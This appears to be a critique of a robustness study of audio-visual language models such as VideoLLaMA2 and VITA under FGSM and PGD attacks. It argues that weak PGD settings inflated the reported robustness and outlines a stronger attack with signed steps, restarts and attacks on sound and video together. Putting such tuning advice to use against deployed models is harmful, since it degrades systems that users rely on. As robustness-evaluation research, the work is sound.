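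| Model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Sound only, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV-MAE (traditional) | 82.3% | 43.2% | 31.4% | 46.0% |
| VideoLLaMA2, fine-tuned | 78.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 17.1% |
| VITA, fine-tuned | 84.3% | 83.6% | 84.1% | 9.9% |

The two language models recognize few of these actions from sound alone, so clean sound can't explain why they did so well. The attacks must have left most of the useful information in the video intact. That could be because the models are robust, but the attacks may also have been weak, since iterative PGD did less damage than one-step FGSM in three of the eight comparisons on language models across two datasets.

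The step size is a likely cause. The budget was 0.01, and PGD took ten steps, each equal to 0.5 times the gradient according to the printed formula. If the largest gradient value were 0.0001, ten steps would change a pixel by at most 0.0005, a twentieth of the budget. If the code instead used the sign of the gradient, as PGD usually does, each step would be 50 times the budget, so pixels would jump between the two limits and the attack couldn't make fine adjustments. PGD worked well on CAV-MAE, but the same step size can be far too small for another model.

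Other attacks on VideoLLaMA2 cast further doubt on the claim. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary event classifiers to compute 100 adversarial examples, changing both sound and video, and report that 74 fooled VideoLLaMA2. They don't say how many of those clips it would have misidentified without an attack, and the budget and question differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. The *SoundBreak* attacks also fooled VideoLLaMA2 through its sound input, which Zhao and colleagues hadn't altered, but the perturbations were loud.

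A convincing rerun would start with a differentiable version of the audio preprocessing, then attack the sound, the video and both together. For PGD on the video, signed steps of about 0.001 would be a reasonable starting point, and the attack would need enough steps and restarts for accuracy to stop falling. If the language models still kept most of their accuracy, and perturbations made on other models lowered it no further, the claim that they are robust would be much stronger.
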